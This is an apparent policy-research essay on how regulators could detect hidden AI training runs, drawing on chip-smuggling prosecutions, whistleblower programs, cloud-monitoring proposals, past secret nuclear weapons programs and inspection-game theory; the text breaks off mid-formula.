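A developer with undeclared chips needs people to install, power and repair them, and usually had to buy them from someone. American prosecutors have charged several people with diverting Nvidia chips to China, and their filings are the best public record of how such operations are exposed. Payments, shipping records and seized phones provided much of the evidence. Satellite images and electricity bills played no visible part in the four cases below.

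### Four diversion cases

Payments from unexpected sources helped expose ALX Solutions, a small company in California. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, export records showed at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The supposed customers had never paid ALX. Its money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including one payment of $1 million. Agents then searched the office and found messages about the shipments on the two defendants' phones.

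Money also features in the case against Hao Global, a Houston company that pleaded guilty along with its owner. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes more than $50 million in wire transfers from China and false shipping papers. After officers detained some of the goods, one of two other defendants allegedly discussed what to tell the authorities to get them back, and prosecutors now cite those conversations. Both of these defendants were in custody when officials announced the case. On the same day, according to The Wire China, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, one of the models in the smuggled shipments.

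The largest case involves servers that prosecutors value at about $2.5 billion. In March 2026, they charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The company is not a defendant. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, but prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China. Prosecutors also cite a recording, made the day before a Commerce Department inspection, of people preparing to deceive the inspectors. One of the three people charged, a contractor, has pleaded guilty and must testify if prosecutors ask.

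According to prosecutors, a physical count missed a diversion that was later exposed through people and records. This should worry anyone designing a chip registry, because a registry depends on inspectors counting chips.

In the fourth case, roughly two years passed between the shipments and the arrest. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that the owner of a technology company used false paperwork and shipped through third countries. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) names the company as Earthmade Computer and dates the exports to 2023 and 2024.

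The third column below converts each sum into H100s at the price Scher and colleagues used, about $31,000 each. These figures are only a guide to scale, since some of the goods were other chip models or whole servers.

| Case | Value of goods | Roughly how many H100s | Shipments | Charges made public | Pleas and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | 600 to 3,000 | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | Two people charged; maximum 20 years |
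| Hao Global | At least $160 million | 5,000 | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | Owner and company pleaded guilty; maximum 10 years for the owner |
| Super Micro servers | About $2.5 billion | 80,000 | From about October 2023 | March 2026 | One guilty plea, with sentencing in September 2027; one not-guilty plea; one defendant at large |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million | 10,000 | 2023 to 2024 | October 2026 | Owner arrested on three counts |

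Actual sentences can be much lighter than the maximum. In June 2026, a court in the California district handling the ALX case sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Finding an operation also doesn't guarantee a conviction. EconoTimes reviewed five prosecutions with a total of 14 defendants, and a court excluded key evidence in one of them.

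Any of these operations could have supplied a covert run of some size. The smallest probably involved more than the 544 chips that Rahman's 34-site run needs, and the largest involved roughly the 75,000 chips of Rahman's 4,706-site run. ALX allegedly exported chips for nearly three years before the arrests, longer than the two years Rahman allows an evader. Investigators may have known about some of these schemes long before they made an arrest, but a training run would have continued in the meantime.

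### What the traces can and can't tell a regulator

Mismatched records seem to have been the most useful evidence. Comparing a false shipping paper with bank records can expose it. In another of the cases EconoTimes describes, a routine customer check could have revealed that the stated buyer of the chips was a real-estate firm that had never completed a property deal.

Court papers show more about how prosecutors intend to prove a case than about what first made anyone suspicious. A tip from a rival or a former employee may have prompted a review of export records, and the government has good reason to keep such a tip secret. The phones seized at ALX clearly helped to prove the offence rather than reveal it, because agents took them in the week before the arrests, after the records had already implicated the company.

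Much of this evidence exists because the goods crossed a border. Exporters have to declare what they are shipping and who is buying it, and investigators can check those declarations. A firm that trains in secret on chips bought in its own country makes no such declaration. A registry of each chip's owner and location would fill this gap, since investigators could compare its entries with payments and deliveries.

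This record leaves out operations that nobody discovered. The four cases add up to about $3 billion, or some 95,000 H100s at the same price. That is about a seventh of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. Other cases and press investigations account for more of that total, but the total depends on a guess about how much smuggling is discovered. When Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to prevent AI chip smuggling, he complained that violations too often go "unreported and undetected" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips*, 2025).

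The missing cases also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose that hidden operations last five years on average before discovery, with a constant chance of discovery each month. Of those that began three years ago, about 45% will have come to light, after an average of 16 months. The true average is nearly four times as long as a study of only those cases would suggest.

The sample is probably also skewed towards people who left traces in bank and export records, because investigators search those records. A careful or government-protected operation may have weaknesses that no American indictment has described.

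### More sites, more witnesses

Splitting a project among many sites makes each one harder to see from outside, but it involves more people. Every site needs a room, a power supply and an internet connection, so the developer has to deal with a landlord, a utility and a network company. People also have to install the machines and come back when they break. Rahman's 34-site run would need around 180 repairs in two years.

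The smuggling cases show that moving the hardware alone takes many people. The alleged network around Hao Global included go-between buyers, workers at several warehouses, people hired to inspect the goods, and employees of a logistics company in Hong Kong and an AI company in China. In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China. The 34-site run would need 68 servers with eight chips each, and people would still have to run the sites after the smugglers delivered the servers.

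A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If *n* people know enough to give a project away, and each has a chance *p* of doing so in any year, the chance that it stays hidden for *T* years is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*nT*</sup>

If *p* is 1%, a project with ten such people has an 82% chance of lasting two years, and one with a hundred has a 13% chance. The 1% is invented, and real people influence one another, so these figures are illustrations of the effect, not predictions.

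It is hard to decide who should be counted in *n*. Under the draft treaty, a site with no more than 16 H100-equivalents doesn't have to register, so an electrician who wires one sees only a lawful room. Only someone who knows that the rooms are working on the same model knows of an offence. A single unregistered hall with all 544 chips would involve fewer people, but any technician there who understood the rule could report it. As the number of sites grows, the number of people who see one therefore grows much faster than the number who know about the offence.

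When a project is split across many sites, the authority has to connect pieces of information that mean little separately. Thirty-four leases and thirty-four power accounts are unremarkable until somebody notices that the same source is paying for them all. The engineers who run the joint job know that the sites are connected, and a supplier who has sold the project several batches of servers might know too. A reward for informants would have to tempt these people.

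### Paying people to report

Insiders have good reasons to keep quiet, since they often earn money from the project and may lose their jobs or go to prison if they talk. A reward gives them a reason to report it. It also makes it harder for accomplices to trust one another, because each could profit by reporting first.

The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30% of the penalties collected in large cases. By late 2024 it had paid out more than $2 billion. Since no award can exceed 30%, those cases must have brought in at least $6.7 billion. That is an impressive record, though we can't tell from it how many of the frauds the commission would have found anyway.

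The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a similar program at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office, but it isn't law. Its latest status in wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* is "Held at the desk", meaning that it is waiting in the House. It will lapse if the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

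PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* summarizes the House version of the bill. Anyone whose original information led to a collected fine of more than $1 million would receive 10% to 30% of it, even if they were not a US citizen. Employees could sue an employer who retaliated against them.

A reward tied to the fines the government collects works better against some offenders than others. Penalties and forfeitures over illegal exports of chip technology to China totaled nearly $420 million in the 12 months to May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A single civil penalty of $252 million against the equipment maker Applied Materials made up 60% of that. An informant in such a case could have earned between $25 million and $76 million under the House bill. A small front company may have no money left by the time the authorities reach it, in which case the informant would get nothing.

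A covert training run falls somewhere in between. If a court fined the owner of the 34-site run the $31 million that its hardware cost, the award would be $3 million to $9 million, enough to persuade most engineers to report it. For the two-site run that breaks the draft treaty's ban, the award under the same rule would be $160,000 to $480,000, much less persuasive to someone risking a career. A program meant to enforce a low compute threshold would need a minimum award, or a fund that didn't depend on the offender's wealth.

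These whistleblower measures would probably do little to expose a project run by a state. An engineer at a secret government site can't sue for retaliation and might face a treason charge or fear for relatives who stay behind. The government could also deny them a passport. A few people might defect out of conviction or for money, and the House bill's inclusion of foreigners would help them, but tips would probably be much rarer than those a securities regulator gets from office workers.

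A state that buys chips abroad is more exposed than one that makes its own, because its suppliers live under other governments. The FBI alleges that Earthmade's owner sold the Chinese government "hundreds of millions of dollars' worth" of the technology. If so, an American warehouse worker or bookkeeper could have reported the purchases and collected a reward at home.

### What a cloud company can see

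A developer who rents computing power doesn't have to import servers or hire repair crews, but the cloud company can see how hard its machines are working. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that this information is enough to catch compute structuring. They build on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), which found that providers already hold most of the data needed to estimate what kind of work a customer is doing and how much.

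Their method has three steps:

1. The provider compares each job's total operations, speed and internal data traffic with set limits. A job that exceeds any one of them counts as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest setting the first limit at 10²⁴, so that slices of a larger run still count.
2. It adds up each customer's flagged jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that ran side by side while exchanging data.
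3. It refers the customer for inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three to four years.

A customer can add meaningless activity to make training look like something else, but can't remove the computing that training requires. Seferis and Fist therefore set the limits low and accept false alarms, which they think are manageable because few customers can afford frontier training.

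That is reasonable at 10²⁶ operations, where the speed limit for a three-year run is about 1,100 H100s at full speed. The limit would be about 110 for the EU's threshold and 11 for the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴, where inspectors would have to look into any customer who rented two ordinary servers for long. At a threshold that low, a method that works for frontier runs could leave an authority with too many innocent customers to investigate.

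Seferis and Fist did not test their argument on real cloud data, and it depends on three conditions. Fewer than ten providers must be able to host a frontier run, and those providers must check who their customers are and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The first condition fails for smaller runs, since far more than ten companies can rent out a few hundred chips. The other two are mostly matters of law, and the law does not yet require them. In June 2026, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* found that American cloud companies had no binding duty to verify customers or share what they learned.

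Optimists and pessimists about cloud monitoring disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether providers share records. Seferis and Fist describe what providers could detect if they all monitored their customers and shared what they found. Without shared records, a customer who splits a training run among three providers looks like a medium-sized client to each, and no single provider is at fault for missing the full run.

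The other uncertainty is technical. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the separate parts of a run hardly needed to exchange data. They considered this unlikely because the experiments they cite used only four groups of eight chips and models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, a model more than 70 times larger, has since been trained by about 17 participants at a time. Merging updates every 30 steps and shrinking each one 146-fold cut traffic to about 1/4,400 of what full updates at every step would need. Regulators would have to set the limit on data exchange lower than the 2024 experiments suggested, and revise it as methods improve. The exchanges still happen at regular intervals, a pattern Seferis and Fist expect to be recognizable.

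According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a bill pending in Congress known as RASA would extend export controls to remote access, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could then require cloud providers to verify both buyers and end users. Carnegie also gives a reason to hesitate, because the US government can see some of what Chinese companies are doing while they rent from American clouds. The same applies to a domestic developer who is considering hiding a run. If strict checks lead that developer to use privately owned chips instead of rented ones, the authority loses the cloud company's records and has to rely on sellers, landlords and staff.

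## What secret nuclear weapons programs gave up for concealment

Nuclear weapons programs are the longest record of governments accepting slower or costlier methods in return for secrecy. Unlike the smuggling prosecutions, they also show how a state behaves when it hides a project on its own territory. Iraq, Iran, Syria and South Africa each kept a nuclear program secret for far longer than the two years that Rahman allows for a covert training run. Of the four, only South Africa had built a bomb by the time its program became public.

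The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the material. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or uranium that is about 90% uranium-235, a light form of the metal that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Raising that share is called enrichment.

### States that sprint and states that hide

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, asked how countries seek the bomb rather than why. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguished four strategies, which his book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) developed further:

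- Sprinters build as fast as they can, because nobody is in a position to stop them.
- Hedgers acquire the technology but put off the decision to build a weapon.
- States in "sheltered pursuit" have a powerful friend that tolerates the program.
- Hiders have no such friend and expect an attack or sanctions if anyone finds out.

The Manhattan Project, the first sprint, was secret, although NDU Press (2024) calls sprinting "an open dash to the bomb". Unlike a hider, though, the United States could build on any scale it liked. Its plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit (R. Scott Kemp, who studies nuclear proliferation at MIT, quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*).

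Countries that hid their nuclear weapons programs have rarely succeeded. According to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, 19 countries have tried to develop nuclear weapons and 10 have succeeded. Of those ten, six sprinted, three (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) were sheltered by a major power, and only South Africa hid its program all the way to a bomb. Vipin Narang says that most hiders "get caught along the way", such as Libya, Iraq and Syria. In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), he argues that the pressure to hide helps everyone else because it makes a program less efficient and leaves more time to detect it.

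These numbers don't show how much of the failure came from hiding. In Narang's theory, states hide because they are vulnerable, so hiders tend to have smaller economies, fewer scientists and more dangerous enemies than sprinters. The count also depends on how one classifies a few countries. The 2017 article describes North Korea's program as secretive and successful, whereas the book credits its success to China's protection. If North Korea counted as a hider, the number of successful hiders would double.

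Narang's theory still gives regulators a reason to study states that hide their nuclear weapons programs. In *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of Narang's book, Shaw (2022) reports that Narang predicts many future states seeking nuclear weapons will hide their programs, because most of the remaining candidates could not withstand an effort to stop them.

### Iraq: a plant built from unrestricted parts

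In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that was close to starting up. USC Dornsife, citing a 2011 study, describes Iraq's pursuit of a bomb before the attack as "directionless and disorganized". That study, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons program and pushed it onto a harder and slower technical route.

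Iraq pursued electromagnetic separation, in which a strong magnet bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter ones land apart from the heavier ones. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and later declassified much of it. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that the method attracted Iraqi planners because they could learn it from published papers, build prototypes themselves and buy the main equipment without facing export controls. They also knew that it would take a long time to develop, cost a lot, need many workers and waste uranium.

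Secrecy may also have ruled out gaseous diffusion, a method that pumps uranium gas through fine barriers. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, the former UN inspectors Davis and Kay report that Iraqi officials told them they had decided against it partly because buying the supplies would attract attention. But according to Albright, Iraq worked on diffusion for years with little progress, and a former senior official said the team had never managed to separate uranium even in the laboratory. The officials may have exaggerated their fear of discovery because it was less embarrassing than admitting failure.

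Nobody could price the program precisely, even after inspectors had walked through the buildings. Davis and Kay estimate that the whole program was worth $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, accounted for $2 billion to $3 billion of that. Albright says only that enrichment by all methods cost more than $1 billion.

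Iraq got very little for the money. Tarmiya's designers planned for 70 separators and 15 to 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. When American bombing stopped the work in early 1991, eight separators were running. By Iraq's account, the plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%, containing about 24 grams of uranium-235. Secrecy was one cause of the delay, and Albright also describes technical failures and a feud between two of the program's leaders.

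The program stayed hidden for about a decade, although inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear material, regularly inspected two declared reactors at the site where much of the research took place. Western analysts had noticed Tarmiya but thought it might be a missile factory or a centrifuge plant. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission hit Tarmiya's largest building with a few rockets, and hundreds of people rushed to carry equipment out. The Americans concluded from this that the building was important.

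An engineer who defected in May 1991 explained what the plant was for. In June, inspectors photographed about 100 trucks leaving a military compound carrying hidden equipment, and Iraq then admitted to its enrichment work. But the inspectors did not learn of an emergency plan to make one bomb from reactor fuel until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents.

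### Iran: fifteen years with little to show

Iran chose the gas centrifuge, a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. One machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so engineers connect many into a "cascade" that passes the gas from one stage to the next. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that Iran received its first drawings and parts in 1987. They came from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied the designs while working in the Netherlands.

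Secrecy slowed Iran's program and kept it from using good suppliers. Iran had to learn from old Pakistani centrifuge parts and drawings bought on the black market, and it did not begin testing its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, until April 2006, 19 years after the first delivery. By contrast, a team of no more than 15 people at an American company built and ran a cascade within 15 months in the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive (2012). That team had help from government research and no reason to hide from its suppliers.

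Iran resumed enrichment in January 2006 after a suspension of more than two years, and tested the first cascade only three months later. In all the years before 2002, while the program was secret, Iran had by its own account carried out only a few small tests with uranium gas. The later progress built on that earlier work, but Iran could also now install machines in a plant that was no longer secret.

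Iran kept the program secret for about 15 years. Non-governmental sources revealed it in August 2002, and six months later Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants. Inspectors then found that Iran had failed to report earlier experiments. In September 2009, the American, British and French governments revealed another enrichment plant, under construction inside a mountain near Qom.

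More of the history came out because Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse in January 2018 and took 55,000 pages and 183 discs of nuclear records, according to FDD (2019), a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. In June 2025, the IAEA's board was still demanding an explanation for uranium particles at undeclared sites, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. Some of Iran's past activities therefore remained unexplained after two decades of questions.

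### Syria: one building and one supplier

Syria pursued plutonium and built a North Korean-designed reactor above ground at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. It had also tried centrifuges but gave them up early because it was making faster progress with the reactor.

The shortcut left Syria dependent on one supplier and one building. Israeli jets destroyed the reactor in 2007, when it was, by Narang's account, within weeks of completion. Iraq had been more cautious and was building a copy of Tarmiya about 200 kilometres northwest of Baghdad, but a second plant costs more money and involves more people who could reveal the program. A program that relies on looking ordinary may also have to do without visible protection. Tarmiya had no air defences or rows of fences, though the army kept outsiders away from the whole area.

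American intelligence officials said in April 2008 that construction at Al Kibar had begun in 2001, so about six years passed before the building was publicly identified. The officials showed photographs from inside it. Narang says nobody expected Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to try hiding a North Korean reactor above ground, which may have helped him for a time.

Syria lost the reactor, but Assad stayed in power for another 17 years. Narang thinks leaders often expect that, if discovered, they will lose the program but stay in power. Saddam Hussein and Libya's Muammar Qaddafi were overthrown. For a government in Assad's position, the expected penalty for cheating may be little more than the money already spent.

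### South Africa: a small arsenal that nobody found

South Africa built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and destroyed them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them. President F. W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993 that the weapons had existed, as Atomic Archive's *Nations on the Threshold* recounts.

South Africa's nuclear weapons program gave up scale. Knox and Squassoni (2021) put the arsenal at half a dozen weapons, and South Africa never openly tested one. It had prepared a test site in the Kalahari desert, but abandoned it under American and Soviet pressure after a Soviet satellite spotted it in 1977. The episode shows how a country can give up the most visible part of a secret program and keep the rest.

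Foreign governments suspected South Africa well before 1993. Its foreign minister, Pik Botha, told American leaders in 1981 that the country's nuclear "capacities" were expanding. But foreign governments lacked solid information, especially about how much uranium South Africa could enrich. Narang attributes this gap to skilful deception and to geography, because the United States watched the Southern Hemisphere less closely.

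South Africa also had an easier task than the other three. It had not joined the treaty when it built its weapons, so it was not breaking it and did not have to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. A hidden AI project would be in a similar position in a country that had not joined a compute agreement.

| Program | Main sacrifice | Cost | Time hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
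| Iraq | An efficient method of enrichment | $5–10 billion for the whole program | About 10 years | War, defectors and inspections |
| Iran | Speed and reliable suppliers | No firm figure | About 15 years | Non-governmental sources, later foreign intelligence |
| Syria | A second site and a choice of suppliers | No firm figure | About 6 years | Foreign intelligence |
| South Africa | Scale and testing | No firm figure | Until 1993, though others suspected | Its own announcement |

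Routine inspections of declared sites did not reveal any of these programs. Much of the evidence came from insiders and documents, as it did in the chip-smuggling cases. Attempts at concealment also sometimes exposed what they were meant to hide, as at Tarmiya in 1991. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes a recent example from China, which put inflatable domes over new missile silos, partly to hide them from satellites. Researchers recognized the domes at a training area, then looked for them elsewhere and found three more fields with room for 320 silos.

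### Did the centrifuge make secrecy cheap?

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that the trade-off between secrecy and efficiency has largely disappeared. According to Kemp, nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials, and other countries would find it enormously difficult to detect a plant that used it. In a passage Milan quotes, Kemp describes a plant that could enrich enough uranium for a bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million. Tarmiya, designed for one or two bombs a year, cost at least a hundred times as much and had a 175-megawatt substation.

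The saving comes from how much each machine achieves. Every stage of enrichment multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to the heavier form by a separation factor, α. Getting from natural uranium to 90% means raising that ratio about 1,250-fold, so the number of stages, *n*, is roughly the solution to

α<sup>*n*</sup> = 1,250

Wood and colleagues give a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges and at most 1.004 for gaseous diffusion. The gas needs about 39 stages at a factor of 1.2 but nearly 1,800 at 1.004, and each diffusion stage needs compressors to push the gas along. A diffusion plant therefore uses about 10,000 watts per square metre, while a centrifuge plant uses 160, about the same as a restaurant. Infrared cameras can't pick out a centrifuge plant, and it leaks so little gas that sensors would have to be within a few kilometres to detect it.

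A 1960 study for the US government by the company Union Carbide had already concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. It estimated that an industrial country would need about five years, a partly industrialized one six and a half, and a non-industrial one eight. It also concluded that non-industrial countries would need help from an industrial one and would struggle to keep the plant completely secret.

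Centrifuges turned out to be simpler to engineer than the Manhattan Project's scientists had thought. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, summarizes an article in which Kemp found that three modest design changes solved nearly all the mechanical problems that had defeated those scientists. By then at least twenty countries had built or acquired centrifuges.

The cases support Kemp on detection. Iran's program stayed out of public view for 15 years, and North Korea's is an even better example. In July 2008, there was no public evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant. Outsiders first saw inside one in November 2010, when North Korea let the American scientist Siegfried Hecker visit. The plant had about 2,000 centrifuges, which Arms Control Wonk (2010) considered plenty for a bomb program.

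These programs give much less support to Kemp's claim that centrifuges are easy to build. Iraqi planners decided in 1981 that centrifuges were too difficult for them. They started a centrifuge program in 1987 with extensive help from German experts, but four years later they were still a few years from a plant that could make 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. Libya bought centrifuge parts and drawings from Khan, then gave up its program after the United States and Britain persuaded it to. Iran, with the same supplier, took almost two decades to get a cascade running.

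Kemp answers this in MIT News' *3 Questions*, where he says a study of 21 centrifuge programs found that the one remaining hard part is knowing how to run research and development. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at that because of their political and bureaucratic institutions. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since one can always blame a failure on bad management. Secrecy probably also makes bad management worse, because a hidden team can't easily hire outsiders, compare notes with foreign colleagues or complain to a supplier about faulty parts.

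The centrifuge therefore reduced the money, power and floor space needed for secrecy far more than it reduced the time. Low-communication training could have a similar effect in AI, since it makes small sites usable, but a hidden project's engineers would have to debug an unfamiliar method on their own.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds this history encouraging because the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but the programs it missed were abandoned or discovered before they produced a weapon. Iraq came close to producing one, which persuaded governments to strengthen inspections. Baker concludes that checking AI development on large numbers of specialized chips could become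 no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed.

That conclusion depends on governments preparing secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly in a crisis. It also applies mainly to hardware that inspectors can reach. The hidden sites that Rahman models correspond to the undeclared plants that the older IAEA system missed.

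Nuclear material is easier to count than chips. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and hardly anybody outside the nuclear industry has a reason to buy them. AI chips have millions of lawful uses, so a few hundred missing ones would not stand out. Baker's estimate that inspections would be affordable assumes that ordinary commercial chips can't be used to evade the rules. Pluralis's run on consumer graphics cards seems to weaken that assumption, although the run was far below any legal threshold.

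Chips are easier to control than centrifuges in another respect. Kemp argues against relying on technology controls because a state can make a basic centrifuge with ordinary tools and materials, but no state can make an advanced AI chip that way. One company manufactures about 90% of these chips. If inspectors tracked all new chips from the factory, an evader would be more like Iraq in 1981, which was looking for an inferior method that needed no controlled parts, than like the builder of Kemp's cafeteria-sized plant.

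A bomb needs about as much uranium today as it did decades ago, so inspectors can plan around a fixed amount, but the compute needed for a given AI ability has been falling about threefold a year, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Union Carbide expected a small centrifuge plant to need 4 megawatts, where a diffusion plant needed hundreds or more. Switching to centrifuges cut power use by perhaps a hundredfold, but the industry took decades to do it. At threefold a year, AI developers would cut the compute they need by as much in a little over four years. Over a decade, about the length of Iraq's program, the cut would be nearly 60,000-fold, though the trend may not last that long.

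Baker suggests updating compute thresholds as methods improve. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, goes further and argues that training compute is useful for now but cannot be a permanent proxy for ability, partly because models can gain new abilities by using more computing when they answer questions. A treaty on AI would therefore need regular revision, and each revision would reopen the argument over what inspectors may see. (How many inspections are enough is a question for the mathematical theory that grew up around arms control.)

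Late discovery is also worse with AI than with nuclear weapons. Israel could end Syria's project by bombing one building weeks before the reactor was ready. But a developer can copy a trained model to other places in hours, and destroying the training chips doesn't destroy the copies. Daley says that a system which detects a banned run only after the model has been trained and copied can inform overseers, but too late to warn them.

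The nuclear cases are discouraging because they suggest that a hidden training run could finish before outsiders discover it. Suppose that outsiders take ten years on average to discover a hidden program, roughly as in the first three cases, and that the detection hazard is constant. A two-year project would then have an 82% chance of finishing undiscovered. Iraq and Iran were vulnerable partly because their inefficient programs took so long. A scattered training run is also inefficient, but its developer can keep it to two years by buying more chips.

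The 82% figure is only an illustration. Satellites are much better than they were during Iraq's secret nuclear program, though they can't identify the smallest computing sites. A developer would also have to spend time gathering chips and people before the training run began, which adds to the time in which it could be discovered. Discovery after two years could still be useful if the first model was only a step towards something more dangerous.

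A state may not need a hidden site. Wood and colleagues warn that a declared plant making reactor fuel could begin producing weapons-grade uranium within days, and that a plant large enough to supply one commercial reactor could make enough for dozens of bombs a year. A declared data center needs even less preparation, because the same chips can run a permitted job one day and a banned one the next. A government with many declared chips might prefer to expel the inspectors and train at full efficiency. This would be a sprint in Narang's terms, and finding hidden buildings would not prevent it.

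### The programs nobody can count

Any estimate of how often concealment succeeded leaves out the programs that stayed secret. Historians know about South Africa's bombs mainly because its government chose to reveal them. Knox and Squassoni also mention unreported nuclear activities in South Korea, Egypt and other treaty members, which were discovered but never became famous cases. Some governments may have started similar work, lost interest and destroyed the records.

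A complete count would probably contain more abandoned programs than secret arsenals. A state that builds a bomb to deter its enemies has to let them know, or at least suspect, that it exists, and a test is hard to hide. Leaving out undiscovered programs could therefore make hiding look more dangerous than it is, even if few of those programs produced finished weapons.

Nuclear history may contain few successfully hidden weapons programs partly because success eventually becomes visible. Success is less likely to expose a secret AI program, because a company or government could use the model for research, hacking or trading without telling anyone that it existed.

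## Mathematical models of inspection and detection

The record of past projects can't show how a developer would behave under rules that don't exist yet. Someone thinking of cheating considers the rules and how often anyone checks before deciding. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can model this decision as an inspection game between an inspector who can't check everything and an inspectee who might gain by breaking a rule. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, trace these games to studies of arms control in the 1960s and survey later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

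### Why both sides act at random

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) provides the simplest example, ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Passengers would stop paying if inspectors checked nobody, but if inspectors checked everybody, all the passengers would pay and the operator would be tempted to cut the number of inspectors because they collected no fines. Any predictable plan gives one side a reason to change what it does, so the only stable outcome is for both sides to act partly at random.

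Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the operator €1.50. If inspectors check 5% of passengers, dodging costs a passenger €3 on average, the same as a ticket. If 2.5% of passengers dodge, the operator collects an average of €1.50 in fines per check, which just covers the cost of checking. At those two rates, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

In reality, Munich's inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that regular fare dodgers recognize inspectors before being checked.

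In the early 1960s, the mathematician Melvin Dresher extended the problem to inspections over time. In his game, an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. The inspectee can count the visits and will cheat at most once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version, and its smallest case is easy to work out by hand.

An inspector can make one visit to a developer's declared data center over two months. The developer could run a banned job there in either month, and a visit in the same month would catch it. The inspector scores +1 for catching the job, −1 if the job succeeds and 0 if the developer never cheats. The table shows the inspector's score for each pair of choices in the first month.

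| | Developer complies | Developer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 (no visits remain, so the developer cheats safely next month) | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 (the inspector will visit next month, so the developer complies) | −1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the inspector visits in the first month. If the developer complies that month, the inspector scores −*p* on average. If the developer cheats, the average is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The inspector wants a *p* that leaves the developer nothing to exploit, so the two must be equal:

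−*p* = 2*p* − 1, which gives *p* = 1/3

The same calculation shows that the developer should cheat in the first month with probability 1/3. Over the two months, the developer then has a 4/9 chance of cheating successfully, a 4/9 chance of never cheating and a 1/9 chance of getting caught. The inspector's average score is −1/3.

For longer periods, von Stengel gives a formula. If the inspector has *m* visits in *n* months and the penalty for getting caught is *b* times the reward for cheating, the developer's expected gain, as a share of that reward, is

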